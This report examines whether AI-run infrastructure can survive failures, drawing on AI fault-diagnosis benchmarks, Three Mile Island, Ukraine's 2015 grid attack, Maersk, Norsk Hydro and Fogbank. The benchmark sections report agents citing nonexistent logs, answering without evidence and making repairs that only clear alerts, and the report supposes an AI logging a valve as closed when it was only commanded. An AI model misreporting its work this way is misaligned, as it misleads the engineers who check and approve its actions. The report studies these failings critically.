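A company that uses several AI models as backups for one another should first make sure they run in different places. It can ask each supplier which data centres serve its model, who owns them and what happens if one is lost. It should ask the same questions of firms whose software has a model inside it. A model on the company's own machines would keep working if a supplier had an outage or withdrew a product. It may be less capable than the best commercial models, but a backup only needs to be good enough to keep the service going. The company also has to test the backup with its full workload, since a few test questions won't reveal a shortage of capacity.

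Using a different model helps catch mistakes far more than giving the same model different instructions. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, mixing models raised the share of the possible improvement that groups of three achieved from 27% to 44%. Mixing instructions, including one that asked for unconventional solutions, raised it only from 41% to 44%. Telling a model to act as a sceptical second engineer is therefore probably a poor substitute for a second model, at least if results from programming carry over to infrastructure.

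A company can also measure how often two models fail on the same cases in its own work. For example, two models might each misdiagnose 50 of 1,000 past faults with known causes. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on two or three. If they are both wrong on 30, the second model can correct at most 20 of the first one's 50 mistakes, and another pair might do better. Past records contain few emergencies, though, and Nogueira and colleagues found that programs failed together even more on extreme inputs. The test set should therefore include difficult cases that engineers invent, such as a fault that occurs while half the sensors are not working.

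Under Littlewood and Miller's formula, a backup that isn't a language model at all may be better still. If a model proposes an order for reconnecting a city's districts, a conventional program can calculate the voltages each step would produce. That program might fail because somebody entered the wrong length for a power line, but it won't misread an ambiguous sentence in a report. The fixed limits and automatic shutdowns around the AI at the ENEOS chemical plant work on a similar principle. An experienced operator is also a different kind of backup, as long as they reach a judgement before seeing the model's answer.

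Even very different methods fail together if they rely on the same bad information. A language model, a voltage calculation and an operator will all go wrong if one faulty sensor is their only source for the state of a switch. In that case, adding a second sensor would help more than adding another model.

Finally, the company has to decide what happens when the backups disagree. If two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. If the decision can wait, a person can look into it, as long as disagreements don't arrive faster than people can handle them. If it can't, the system needs a safe default that engineers chose beforehand, such as leaving a district disconnected until someone has checked the line.

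## AI agents that diagnose failures, and the errors they share with people

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and the water cooling the fuel escaped through it while the operators tried to solve a different problem.

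### How the operators misread Three Mile Island

The lamp that Perrow described, which showed the control signal and not the valve's real position, was only one source of confusion. The operators also had no gauge for the water level around the fuel, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. The circuit was losing water, but steam forming inside it was pushing what remained into the pressuriser, making the level there rise. Their training had taught the operators never to let this tank fill, because the steam at the top cushions changes in pressure. They therefore cut the flow when emergency pumps began adding water.

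Other instruments showed signs of a leak. The pressure kept falling, which made little sense if the circuit had too much water. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so the operators expected a high reading. The gauge for the tank that collected the escaping water was behind the main panel, out of their sight.

At 6:22 a.m. the crew closed a second valve on the same pipe, and the leak stopped. Brian Mehler, a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift, usually gets credit for the idea. Edward Frederick, an operator, testified that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do. About half of the fuel eventually melted.

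Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this kind of error fixation, which means holding to a first explanation of a failure despite evidence against it. Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three forms in 1990. Some people stick to one explanation, some consider many explanations but never the right one, and some insist that nothing is wrong. In an earlier study, Woods watched experienced nuclear crews handle simulated emergencies. The crews caught about half of their own slips in carrying out an action but none of their misdiagnoses, which only people from outside noticed.

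### How AI agents did on test faults

Several research groups have tested whether AI agents can find faults in online services. Each test service consists of many small programs, such as one that takes payments and another that keeps the shopping basket. Researchers introduce a fault, and the agent has to identify it as the root cause of the symptoms it produces. This is hard because a fault in one program often causes errors in another.

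*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 90 such problems in live systems. The agents could read logs and measurements and run commands to repair the fault. Each agent had three 30-minute attempts at every problem. An AI model graded the diagnoses against a checklist and agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses. Software checked whether the repairs had worked. The researchers then repeated the test with distractions, such as an unrelated program that briefly crashed and recovered.

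| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Correct diagnosis, with distractions | Successful repair | Successful repair, with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |

All the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In one problem, the program behind a shop's web pages lacked a setting it needed. Stratus blamed another program's low memory limit, Claude Code blamed a monitoring tool, and neither inspected the faulty program in any run.

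In another problem, the researchers set an invalid password on a database, and a program that depended on the database crashed because it could not log in. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory because the memory limits were low. But they had also found that the program could reach the database over the network and that only the database connection failed, which fits a password fault much better. In one run, the agent mentioned the password-setting command several times as a possible cause but still concluded that the problem was memory.

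Memory may have been a sensible first guess. Suppose low memory causes nine such crashes for every one caused by a wrong password, so the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of memory. Suppose also that a failed login over a working network connection is 30 times as likely if the password is wrong as it is if memory is low. Seeing that evidence should change the odds to 9 to 30, which makes the password the more likely cause, at 30 ÷ 39, or 77%, but an agent that fixates on its first guess keeps the odds at 9 to 1.

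Agents did worst on faults below the level of the software. When a disk returned intermittent errors, three agents failed to identify the mechanism in any of their nine combined runs. They blamed the application's handling of the errors, and none suggested testing the disk. Agents also struggled with overloads that sustain themselves after the trigger is gone, like the one that prolonged Amazon's outage. No agent identified both of the conditions that together caused one of these overloads.

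*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 754 faults on two test services so that every model would investigate the same evidence. Eleven models had to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. On average they got both right 59% of the time on the smaller service and 49% on the larger. GLM-5.1 did best on the smaller service, with 78%, and GPT-5 did best on the larger, with 68%. On the larger service's hardest faults, which slowed it down without producing clear error messages, GPT-5 got none right and the best model got 29%.

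The agents often gave correct answers without the evidence to support them. On the smaller service, GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis on incomplete evidence in 33% of all cases, nearly half of its correct answers. The researchers checked 100 such investigations by three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at an error message that pointed to the fault without tracing it to its source. In 22, it had guessed between explanations when the evidence didn't show which was right. In the other five, it had reached the answer by a valid route that the scoring missed. One agent correctly blamed a delay in a program's code without opening the code, which contained a three-second pause. A guess like that may be enough to choose a repair, but an engineer who has to approve the repair can't check the reasoning.

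*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reasoning errors behind wrong answers. It covered 48,000 diagnoses by six older open models, from Llama 3.2 to Command R+, which were given ready-made alerts and a map of the system. Each model could offer three explanations. The best model named the right component and fault type in one of them 36% of the time on one service and 9% on the other.

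The researchers then defined 16 kinds of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 of the diagnoses. Fixation, which they call anchoring bias, was among the four strongest predictors of a wrong answer. The others were repeating the same reasoning without making progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily and failing to drop a claim that later evidence contradicted. When one of the four was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. This doesn't prove that fixation caused the wrong answers, because a hard fault could produce both.

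### Results from newer models

Scores depend heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best in SREGym but found only 27% of root causes in the two other sets of faults used in *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The newer GPT-5.5 found 51%. *ORCA-Bench*, from Traversal, which develops AI to diagnose failures, was harder still. It has 1,079 incidents and 50 gigabytes of measurements and logs. The best models identified the root cause 25% of the time and offered an implausible one in up to 40% of incidents.

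These benchmarks do not cover the leading models of December 2026, but two reports from November give some indication of how newer agents behave. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI put its agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. That task resembles monitoring infrastructure, and the success rate was much higher than the 25% for writing code that serves models to users. However, monitoring includes noticing that something has gone wrong, which can be much easier than explaining why.

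The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it reported that the models relied on their first attempts at research tasks and preferred their own output to better work by people. If these habits carry over to diagnosis, the newer models may still stop too early, and they may choose their own explanation over an engineer's even when the engineer's is better.

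### Whether these errors are human

Clark and colleagues say that human engineers, unlike the agents, would pursue several hypotheses at once until they found the real cause. But the researchers did not test any engineers, and the crew at Three Mile Island went two hours without working this way.

Huang and colleagues describe a closer comparison, in which an engineer and an AI agent each blamed the part of the system whose measurement had changed most dramatically. At a large cloud company, an engineer investigating a slow service saw the number of active database sessions drop from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that repairing the database had not helped. The real cause was an overloaded processor in another part of the system, where use had risen from 1.6% to 98%. In a separate test, an AI agent investigating a slowdown attributed it to network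 errors on one machine because that measurement had jumped the most, although it was noisy and often jumped under load. The real cause was again an overloaded processor, whose reading had changed less in absolute terms.

Agents in Cloud-OpsBench also often blamed the component that reported an error instead of the one that caused it. Operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake when they took a high water level in one tank to mean that the whole circuit had too much water. Like people, who find it hard to notice what is missing, the agents overlooked missing information, such as the absence of new logs from a failed program.

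But some of the agents' errors are much less human. Riddell and colleagues found models citing alerts and logs that did not exist, or treating made-up results as real. An engineer may misread a gauge but will seldom report a reading from one that does not exist. The small model Qwen3-8B exactly repeated an earlier query in 45% of its steps on one of Wang and colleagues' services, while GPT-5 almost never did. This suggests that better models may stop making some of the stranger errors but still make the more human ones.

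The models may make the same errors as people because they learned from text that people wrote. An incident report usually gives the final explanation and leaves out the hypotheses that engineers rejected, so a model trained on such reports has few examples of people changing their minds to learn from. The model also learns which causes are common, and a wrong guess that follows these frequencies will look human even if the model reached it differently.

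A simpler explanation, though, is that anyone with limited time needs a rule for when to stop looking, and the quickest is to stop at the first good explanation. A basic program that reported the first abnormal reading would make the same mistake without having learned from any human text. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 investigations and found that the types of failure depended more on the software around the model than on the model itself. When Wang and colleagues moved GLM-5.1 from a basic set-up to the Codex software, the share of investigations with complete evidence rose from 38% to 81% on the larger service. Learning from people evidently did not prevent the model from investigating thoroughly.

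So human text may contribute to fixation, but these studies can't show how much, because every model tested had learned from it. A better test would give engineers and models the same faults to diagnose, and check whether both make the same mistake on a given fault more often than expected by chance.

### When people check an AI's diagnosis of an AI

Suppose one AI runs a service, a second AI diagnoses its failures, and an engineer approves the diagnosis. If each independently misses 10% of faults, all three miss one fault in a thousand. Now suppose all the misses come from the most misleading eighth of faults, and each independently misses 80% of those. Each still misses 10% overall (0.125 × 0.8), but all three miss 64 faults in a thousand (0.125 × 0.8³). The second AI may well share weaknesses with the first, since rival models often give the same wrong answers, and the engineer may find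 the same faults misleading.

The engineer's judgment is even less independent of the AI's after reading its report. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a trial at Westermo, a maker of industrial network equipment, in which engineers used AI reports on failed overnight tests. They valued the log entries the AI found, even when they rejected its conclusion. But plausible wrong conclusions could mislead them, and they found the AI's confidence scores hard to interpret.

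The second AI and the engineer may also rely on the same misleading record. An AI that runs a plant might log "valve closed" when it has only sent the command to close the valve, and that entry would be no more reliable than the lamp at Three Mile Island.

A successful repair can also hide a wrong diagnosis. In SREGym, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 62% of the faults it had misdiagnosed, sometimes by applying a standard remedy for the symptom. Clark and colleagues note that in another benchmark, ITBench, repeatedly restarting programs could clear the alert in 8 of 18 repair problems without removing the defect. An engineer who checks only whether the alert has cleared would approve such a repair, and the fault could return.

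### The case for AI diagnosis

Even so, an imperfect diagnosis can be useful if it comes quickly. The three strongest set-ups in SREGym took two to five minutes on average, while Huang and colleagues say a human engineer can take tens of minutes to locate a fault in a live service. An agent can also read far more logs than a person could in that time, and is available at night.

Companies report large time savings from these agents. AWS says that nine teams in Amazon's advertising business used its agent to cut investigation time by 58% and the average time to resolve an incident by 33%. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) describes an incident in which the company's assistant found the root cause 3.5 times faster than its staff. According to Augment Code, the video company Kuaishou used a team of agents on 483 emergencies, and they correctly identified both the faulty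 service and the type of failure in 82% of them, compared with 42% for a single agent. AWS and Grafana Labs sell the tools they describe, and Grafana's single incident is very little evidence. Kuaishou's result is more impressive because it covers hundreds of real emergencies.

A rough calculation shows when speed makes up for errors. Suppose an engineer needs 40 minutes to find a fault, while an agent needs five and is right 70% of the time. When the agent is wrong, the engineer loses some time, m, on the false lead and then needs the usual 40 minutes. The average search takes

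5 + 0.3 × (40 + m) = 17 + 0.3m minutes

The agent therefore saves time unless a wrong answer misleads the engineer for more than about 77 minutes on average. Such a long delay is unlikely for a web service, where an engineer can try a repair and see within minutes whether it worked. At Three Mile Island, the operators acted on a wrong diagnosis for almost twice that long, and their attempted remedy made the damage worse. AI diagnosis is therefore much safer where staff can quickly test a repair and undo it.

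### Remedies for fixation

One remedy is to make the agent consider rival hypotheses. Datadog sells an agent that generates several possible causes and tests each against the data. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for self-driving heavy vehicles in which several AI analysts work in parallel, each using a different method of diagnosis. A cause that several analysts reach independently ranks higher, which should stop an early guess, or the theory of the person who reported the fault, from dominating. The design is good if the methods differ, but if the analysts share a blind spot, their agreement will make a wrong answer look more convincing.

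Extra agents don't always help. Kuaishou's team of agents did much better than one, but at Westermo a team was about three times slower than a single agent and twice as expensive, with no gain in quality. Correcting specific recurring errors may be more effective. *Beyond Fault Localization* describes DiagGuard, a prototype its designers built to address failures they had seen, such as skipped steps and misread data. It improved accuracy in all 14 set-ups they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

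Another approach is to give the agent a causal model, a map of which faults produce which symptoms. In *Causely*, Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026) describe one that their company sells. For each possible cause, the software multiplies how common the cause is by the probability that it would produce each observed symptom, then picks the cause with the highest result. This is the same reasoning as in the password example, and it takes every observed symptom into account.

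In the company's own trial of 72 runs on a demonstration service, accuracy on an active fault rose from 75% to 100%, and diagnosis took 63% less time. The causal model also made agents less likely to report faults in a healthy system. But the trial was small, and a causal model can only name causes that somebody has included. Learning such a model automatically from data is harder. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested one method that does this, which missed the root cause entirely in 71 of 89 cases because it had too few measurements to learn from. Another method gave an AI model a shortlist of up to 15 possible causes, but the list included the real cause only 58% of the time, and the AI model could not find the missing causes by reasoning about the list.

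Agents can also learn from past incidents. Huang and colleagues built a system that turns earlier successes and mistakes into written rules, such as a warning not to rely on database session counts alone. The system keeps a new rule only if it helps on the cases it came from and does no harm on others. With GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 51% to 66%. Past incidents can also mislead agents, since similar symptoms may have different causes. When Wang and colleagues showed three models examples of earlier successful diagnoses, average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on one of two services but fell from 58% to 56% on the other.

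The remedy closest to what happened at Three Mile Island is to bring in a fresh investigator. Asking an agent to review its own work helps less. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a review step raised GLM-5.1's accuracy by only two or three percentage points and did not make its evidence more complete. A new agent that has not seen the first diagnosis should do better, and starting one costs little. But all nine SREGym runs on the faulty disk started fresh, and all nine missed it. A new agent can avoid fixating on the first agent's guess, but it will still have any blind spot that all the agents share. Finding a fault in that blind spot requires a different kind of investigator, such as an engineer who knows the hardware and looks at the raw readings before the AI's report.

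After the accident, American regulators required nuclear plants to have a technical adviser on each shift, an engineer who assesses the plant without working the controls. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before they knew the cause. A crew following these procedures keeps water flowing over the fuel even if its diagnosis is wrong. Operators of an AI-run service could prepare similar instructions for keeping it safe while people and AI agents look for the fault.

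## Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 and running it by hand

Staff can sometimes restore a service before anyone has explained why it failed. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors, and staff restored it within about six hours. The US government issued its formal report on the attack two months later, when the companies were still operating their substations by hand.

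### How crews restored the supply

A distributor takes electricity from the high-voltage transmission grid and delivers it to homes and businesses through substations. Each substation has circuit breakers, heavy switches that connect and disconnect lines. Control-room staff normally watch and operate the breakers remotely through a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition).

The outages began at about 3:30 p.m. and reached all three companies within half an hour, as breakers opened at dozens of substations. The companies also lost many of their computers, some of their telephones, and the devices that carried commands to the substations. Those devices were beyond repair, so staff could not have closed the breakers remotely even with a working control-room computer.

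Engineers therefore went to the substations and operated the breakers there. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), funded by the US Department of Energy, puts the whole outage at six hours. Kyivoblenergo, one of the three distributors, reported that 30 of its substations had been off for three hours, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). E-ISAC shares security information among North American grid companies, and SANS trains security staff.

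E-ISAC and SANS count at least 27 substations across the three companies and think the real total was probably higher, while Idaho National Laboratory counts more than 50. The higher figure is more plausible, since Kyivoblenergo alone reported 30.

The companies took much longer to return to normal operation than to restore electricity. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government alert that drew on interviews with company staff, reported in late February 2016 that all three companies were still running under "constrained operations". According to Idaho National Laboratory, they still could not operate their breakers remotely more than two months after the attack.

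E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because few of the country's customers lost power, and only for hours. But they add that the companies probably saw the attack as serious. The companies restored power quickly by switching to manual operation, then had to keep running their systems by hand through two months of winter.

Ukraine's national grid operator, Ukrenergo, used the same fallback a year later, when one of its substations lost power just before midnight on 17 December 2016. The company switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes, according to a presentation by Slowik (2018).

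### What made manual operation possible

The equipment still had manual controls. If the breakers had accepted commands only over the network, the crews could not have closed them when they arrived. LMU's *Ukraine Power Grid* (2026), a set of university lecture notes, credits the grid's design for letting people at a substation override the automation. The attack also did little damage to the electrical equipment itself.

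The crews also knew the equipment. Closing a breaker onto a damaged line can injure people or burn out a transformer, so someone has to judge whether the line is safe. That judgment was easier than after a storm because the lines were mostly sound. The crews also knew they had to put the breakers back as they had been that morning.

Manual operation takes a lot of people. Suppose a crew needs 90 minutes to reach a substation, check it and restore it. Each crew can then restore four in six hours, so restoring 50 in that time takes 13 crews. Keeping one person at each of the 50 around the clock afterwards to watch for problems would take about 200 people working 42 hours a week. A company can manage with fewer if crews visit the substations in turn, but it then finds out about problems later.

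Finally, the network was simple enough to run by telephone. The transmission grid was still live, so crews could reconnect customers to a strong supply without a black start. Restoring one substation was unlikely to disrupt another, so a dispatcher could direct the work one step at a time, although damage to the telephones made this harder.

A larger network overloads the dispatchers. If each substation reports once an hour and a call takes three minutes, 50 substations would keep two or three dispatchers constantly on the telephone, and 500 would keep 25. SCADA can collect the same readings every few seconds.

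### Whether a modern grid could do the same

The attack prompted American officials to ask whether their own power companies could manage without SCADA. FERC (2017), the federal energy regulator, worked with the organisations that oversee grid reliability to study eight of these companies. The study examined how they would restart a grid after a widespread blackout without SCADA or the related software that analyses the grid, which is a harder problem than the one Ukraine faced.

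All eight companies said they could restart their grids without SCADA, though more slowly, by sending staff to operate the equipment on site. Their black-start stations could start without it, and staff could still control the frequency from the power stations and join islands at the substations.

This is encouraging but probably too optimistic about the industry as a whole. The companies were volunteers that FERC had approached partly because it considered them competent, and they were describing their own abilities. Most had never practised a restart without SCADA, although they had trained for losing SCADA during normal operation.

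More recent events show that at least some manual controls still work. In Spain in 2025, crews switched substations by hand where remote control had failed. CircleID's *Denmark Encounters Largest Cyber Attack on Its Critical Infrastructure to Date* (2023) describes an organisation that could no longer see its remote sites and had to intervene manually.

Staffing is a weaker point, because the American companies would need extra people to read meters at substations and telephone the results to the control room. Some planned to use workers who normally maintain or build power lines, and one was adding refresher training because these workers seldom do this work. Most expected traffic to delay their crews, and one had arranged for helicopters. Many substations have no food, water or toilets for people who have to stay there for days.

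Substations also need electricity for their own equipment. The companies' batteries typically last at least eight hours, but all eight companies thought a full restart could take more than a day even with SCADA. Some companies had generators at their most important sites. One company pointed out that a fuel supplier also needs backup power to pump diesel into its delivery trucks and open its garage doors.

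Control rooms had substitutes for their screens, including paper diagrams, coloured pins and magnetic markers. Several companies would compare readings from the field with earlier simulations of the restart. These methods work best early in a restart, when only a few lines are live. As islands (separately powered sections of the grid) grow and join, operators increasingly need software that estimates the state of the whole grid and checks what would happen if another component failed. One company hoped to build a substitute model from readings that staff phoned in, but it would update only once every several hours. Companies might therefore keep islands separate for longer, so that a new failure could not black out the whole area again.

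All of this depends on people being able to talk to each other. The companies had radio systems and satellite telephones, but they worried that mobile networks would be overloaded and that satellite capacity might run short. In 2023, a large exercise for the North American grid again led to recommendations on keeping voice and data links working, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*.

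Wind and solar power make manual operation harder because they add many small sites. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on 29 December 2025 that cut off remote control of more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, although they kept generating electricity. The substations that connect such farms to the grid usually have no staff on site, according to Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*. Running without remote control caused no harm that day, but if the grid had needed the farms to cut their output quickly, somebody would have had to drive to each one or disconnect them from elsewhere on the network.

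### Restoring the software instead

The same attack stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes a recovery that relied more on software than on manual controls. Operators reset the controllers to factory settings and loaded saved copies of the control programs. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

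This method needs a clean copy of the program and someone who can install it, but not someone who can do the controller's job by hand. A company could also keep an earlier version of an AI controller. Reinstalling it would help if someone had damaged the current version, but not if the fault was already in the saved copy.

The repair also destroyed evidence. Resetting the controllers deleted their logs, and investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened. Staff first assumed that one of the contractors working at the plant had made a mistake. The attackers were still in the plant's network when the repairs began, and remained there for more than two and a half hours. The operators had good reason to restart a heating plant quickly in December, but they didn't know that someone could stop it again.

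### Maersk's surviving copy

A backup is useful only if it survives whatever destroys the original. In June 2017, malware disabled much of the computer network of Maersk, the Danish shipping company. Maersk kept control of its ships but could not take bookings normally, and the gates at some of its port terminals stopped working.

To rebuild its network, Maersk needed its domain controllers, the servers that control which users may access which systems. It had about 150, according to WIRED's account, quoted in TimeMachineGo's *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018). The controllers continually copied their data to one another so that any of them could replace any other. Staff found recent backups of almost all the other servers but no separate backup of the domain controllers. Maersk had not planned for losing all of them at once (Bekker, 2018).

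One controller survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Bekker says it was in Ghana, but in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025), Maersk's former security chief recalled a 48-hour power cut in Lagos, Nigeria. Maersk had also lost its internet telephones and the index of its backups, which was on an infected server.

The 150 controllers protected Maersk very well against losing a few offices, but a single common-cause failure could affect them all. One happened to be offline, which was lucky but not extraordinary. If each controller was offline for 44 hours a year, or 0.5% of the time, and these periods were independent, the chance that at least one was offline at a given moment would be 1 − 0.995^150, or 53%. At nine hours a year, it would be about 14%. Maersk could have avoided relying on chance by deliberately keeping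 a recent copy disconnected.

With the surviving copy, Maersk could rebuild quickly. It reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days while staff worked around the missing systems by hand, according to BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory*. The attack still cost the company between $250 million and $300 million.

### Norsk Hydro's factories

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, suffered a cyberattack across its whole organisation on 19 March 2019. Many of its plants kept producing metal using manual procedures, but some divisions coped much better than others. The figures below come from Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*. The last two rows are parts of one division, Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into products such as tubes.

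| Part of the company | Production |
|---|---|
| Energy; Bauxite and Alumina | Normal |
| Primary Metal; Rolled Products | Normal, with more manual operation |
| Extrusion in Europe and North America; Precision Tubing | 80–85% |
| Building Systems | 40–50% |

Building Systems had been almost at a standstill two days earlier, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019). Argus Media's *Outage at Hydro Norwegian aluminium plant* reports that Building Systems later reached about 60%, when the extrusion plants were still using many workarounds that differed from plant to plant.

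The differences probably depended on how much information each product required. A smelter makes large amounts of much the same metal, and experienced staff can keep it going with a few settings and readings. Staff at a plant that makes parts for buildings need to know what each customer ordered, including the shape and size. If those details are on a computer that no longer works, they may be able to run every machine and still not know what to make.

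Hydro also described the manual procedures as "work-intensive", so the divisions with normal output needed extra labour that production figures don't measure. A company can get that labour for a few weeks by asking people to work longer hours, but it may not be able to do so for a year.

### Familiar systems and outside help

In all these recoveries, people understood the system they were restoring. The Ukrainian crews could return the breakers to their earlier positions because those positions still worked. If an AI constantly rearranged a network to suit the weather and demand, its last arrangement might be wrong an hour later. Crews would then need a simpler arrangement that engineers had worked out in advance, even if it wasted some power or left some customers without electricity.

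The Ukrainian staff also knew at once that something was wrong, because breakers opened and customers lost power. If an AI's decisions got worse gradually, staff might have no clear reason to switch to manual operation. After years of leaving the work to AI, they might also have lost some of the skills needed for manual operation.

Help was also available from outside. The rest of Ukraine's grid was working, and Hydro's healthier divisions could keep earning money while the others recovered. E-ISAC and SANS recommend that grid companies arrange to borrow staff and spare parts from one another after an attack. That works when three distributors are in trouble, but if dozens of companies relied on the same AI and lost it on the same day, they would all need the same crews at once.

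## Fogbank and the remaking of a product nobody remembered how to make

The Ukrainian crews restarted equipment that was still intact and that they knew well. It is much harder to make a product again after its factory has closed and its makers have left. The United States had to do this in the 2000s with Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. Outside experts think Fogbank is an aerogel, an extremely light solid full of gas. They think it helps the first stage of a hydrogen bomb set off the second.

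### How production restarted a year late

In the 1980s a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank for the W76, a warhead carried on submarine missiles. The government ended production in the 1990s and dismantled all the facilities except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed Fogbank again to extend the W76's life. By then it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to run it had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

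The NNSA recognised the danger and planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process. In the meantime, it planned to experiment in the pilot plant. It also considered developing a substitute that would be easier to make.

The new plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility on the site in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The contractor and the NNSA also disagreed about which safety rules applied, and the manager of the warhead programme had no authority to settle it. Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003 for lack of money and resumed in 2004, but staff did less of it than planned. The NNSA had shelved the substitute at the start, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests and partly because the agency was confident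 it could make Fogbank again. The agency's review of another warhead programme listed "we did it before so we can do it again" among assumptions that are often wrong.

In March 2007 the NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute, and $24 million to keep a warhead assembly plant in Texas on stand-by, which included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no new warheads to assemble.

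Forgotten knowledge was only part of the problem. The plant also opened late, and according to GAO, the warhead was delayed by almost exactly the same amount of time. But a team that already knew the process would not have needed two years of practice, so a late opening would have done less harm.

The government may also have been right not to keep the old plant. Nobody was planning to refurbish the W76 when production ended. If keeping the plant and its staff ready had cost $7 million a year, ten years would have cost $70 million, about as much as the whole overrun, though the government also had to pay for a new plant.

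### The impurity that made it work

Los Alamos National Laboratory published an account of the technical problem in 2009, which The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records and ran it in a plant that met modern safety standards. Their Fogbank was purer than the original and did not work as intended, because the material needed an impurity that the old process had left behind. The original makers had not known the impurity mattered. Once the new team understood what it did, they added it deliberately and monitored the amount.

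People could follow the records correctly and still fail. Suppose the old raw material contained 2% of an impurity, and the rules allowed up to 3%. Suppose also that the product needed at least 1%, but nobody knew this. Every old batch would have worked, but every batch made from modern raw material with 0.1% would fail, even though that material also met the rules. Impurity limits are usually maximums, so an inspector would see the cleaner material as an improvement.

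Retired staff probably could not have solved this problem either. They might have recognised the faulty batches, because the original scientists had seen similar failures, but they had never known the cause.

The NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. In a public FAQ, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the usual difficulties of starting to make a complex material. It accepted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work, and called the new Fogbank "as good as, if not better than, the original". The denial is defensible if a recipe means written steps, but following those steps did not produce usable Fogbank.

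Software has hidden requirements of the same kind. A billing program might list customers by account number, although its specification doesn't require any order. Another program may come to rely on that order without anyone noticing. If engineers then replace the billing program with one that meets the specification but lists customers differently, the program that relied on the order can fail. An AI that has run a service for years could leave behind many such requirements.

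### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Nobody knew about Fogbank's impurity. More often, people know how to do something but can't fully describe it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that weapons design depends heavily on this kind of knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Riding a bicycle is the usual example, because children learn it by practising and a list of instructions would be little help.

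If the last people with a tacit skill die before teaching anyone, others can recover it only by repeating something like the original trial and error. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped for long enough, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", even though the physics remained in textbooks.

Part of their evidence is that physicists badly underestimated the practical work. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plans for Los Alamos, in 1942, provided for 43 scientists, assistants and secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000. They had to learn, for example, how to mould explosives precisely without cracks or bubbles.

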